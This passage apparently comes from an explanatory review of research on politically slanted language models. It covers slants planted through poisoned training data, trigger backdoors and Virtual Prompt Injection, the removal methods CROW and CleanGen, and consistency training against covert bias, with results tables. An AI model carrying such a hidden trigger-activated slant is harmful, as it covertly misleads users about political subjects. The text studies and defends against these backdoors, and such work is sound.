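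It is also uncertain whether the method would find a political slant. Talaei and colleagues planted each preference by training a model to imitate one given an extra instruction. An instruction affects a model through keys and values, which are also what a cartridge contains. They warn that poisoned data or a backdoor may affect more of the model, so a small cartridge would capture less of the effect. They expect that political framing would also be more complex than a favourite drink, and leave it to future work.

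### Removing a slant

The simplest remedy is to replace the suspect model with a clean one. If no good replacement exists, further training on clean data may help. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed most of a summariser's slant this way, in a quarter of the training steps used to implant it.

Das and colleagues tried two more elaborate methods on their slanted Llama 2 models, neither of which requires knowing the trigger. One of them, CROW, needs only the suspect model's weights. Its designers observed that a model's activations change fairly steadily from layer to layer on ordinary inputs but fluctuate when a trigger is present, so CROW fine-tunes the model to make these changes steadier.

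CleanGen leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged and runs a trusted reference model alongside it, comparing the probabilities the two models give each token. When the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen uses a token from the reference model instead. For example, if the suspect model gives "disastrous" a probability of 0.30 in an answer about a politician and the reference model gives it 0.01, the thirtyfold difference makes the word suspicious.

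CleanGen removed more of the slant than CROW did, bringing the average negativity of the models' answers close to the original model's. CROW had little effect on some negative slants, particularly those from Virtual Prompt Injection, which had been among the strongest. Among slants triggered by a subject, stronger negative ones generally survived removal better, with a correlation of 0.70.

CROW also reduced the models' abilities more. It pushed average MMLU scores well below the original model's, with the largest losses for models trained by DPO and the smallest for those trained by Virtual Prompt Injection. Some models trained for positive slant became more negative than the original after CROW. Das and colleagues call this over-correction and suggest that it happened because training had hardly made these models more positive.

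CleanGen largely preserved MMLU scores, but keeping two models in memory doubles the computation. With CleanGen, some models scored higher than the original. Das and colleagues suggest that the slant training had improved these models' abilities, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since the models trained by supervised fine-tuning and DPO scored below the original before CleanGen was applied.

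The test was also unusually favourable to CleanGen, because the reference model was the original Llama 2, before Das and colleagues slanted it. Anyone who has the original can use it in place of the slanted model, so CleanGen is worth using only if the suspect model can do something the reference model can't. The reference would then be a different model, and the replacement words could introduce its slant instead.

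### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A developer can also train against slant without a clean model or a list of triggers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for a model's existing slant, whatever its cause. They trained on controversial subjects in general, so a slant triggered by one obscure name might survive.

Their target is "covert" bias, which appears when a model handles matching requests about two sides differently. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering to criticise specific doctrines and practices instead. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques that can produce such differences, in seven categories:

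| Category | An example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Presenting one side's most extreme members as typical |
| Framing and emphasis | Burying an inconvenient fact in the middle of a paragraph |
| Wording | Writing that one side "stated" something and the other "claimed" it |
| Agency and causality | "Mistakes were made" for one side, "the minister made mistakes" for the other |
| Sources and authority | "The respected analyst" against "the partisan blogger" |
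| Deflection | Answering a criticism by pointing to the opponent's faults |
| Double standards of evidence | Questioning only one side's claims |

Training used about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers to the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" to serve as anchors, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The model being trained answered the same prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, rated its answer from 1 (like the left-wing anchor) to 5 (like the right-wing anchor), using the list of techniques as a guide.

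Rewarding balance alone would teach the model to be vague, so the judge also rates how helpful the answer is. The reward is the product of the two:

| Answer | Points for balance | Points for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusable | any | 0 | 0 |

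So a helpful answer with a slight slant receives a higher reward than a balanced one that avoids the question. Another 500 requests are for a judgment of how good or bad a particular position or figure is. For these, the reward depends only on helpfulness and ranges from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. Phan and colleagues mixed the two sets of requests and trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B with GRPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier.

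The test used 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, in 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 judged whether the two answers in a pair used the same rhetoric (sentiment consistency) and how helpful each answer was (helpfulness consistency):

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
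| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on both measures, although 61.5% still leaves plenty of unequal treatment. Anthropic's prompt made Claude's rhetoric more consistent but its answers less helpful, whereas training improved both measures. Qwen's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses different requests.

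There is little sign that the model merely overfit to Gemini, the judge that supplied its training rewards. Gemini scored its sentiment consistency at 56.6%, lower than GPT-5.5 did. The lowest score from four judges was 45.2%, about twice what the same judge gave the untrained model.

The evidence that the model kept its abilities is weaker. Phan and colleagues conclude that training preserves helpfulness, and refusals on Anthropic's test fell from 4% to zero. Those results show that the model engages with political requests, but it may still have lost accuracy in mathematics or on political facts.

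What counts as "balanced" also depends on people's choices. The training target lies midway between the two anchors, so if one anchor is more extreme than the other, the trained model will lean towards it. In an audit of four candidate models for writing the anchors, Gemini produced usable pairs 97.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 44.6%, mostly because its left and right versions were too alike. The test similarly depends on which subjects are paired, because treating them equally is fair only if they deserve equal treatment. It pairs the commentators Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes, for example, and empathy with logic.

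Training on these requests also changed answers to quite different questions. When the model had to choose between policies, its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. In another test, the model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups. Before training, its choices implied that the lives of white people and those of other racial groups differed in value by a factor of about 38 on average. After training, the factor was about 3.
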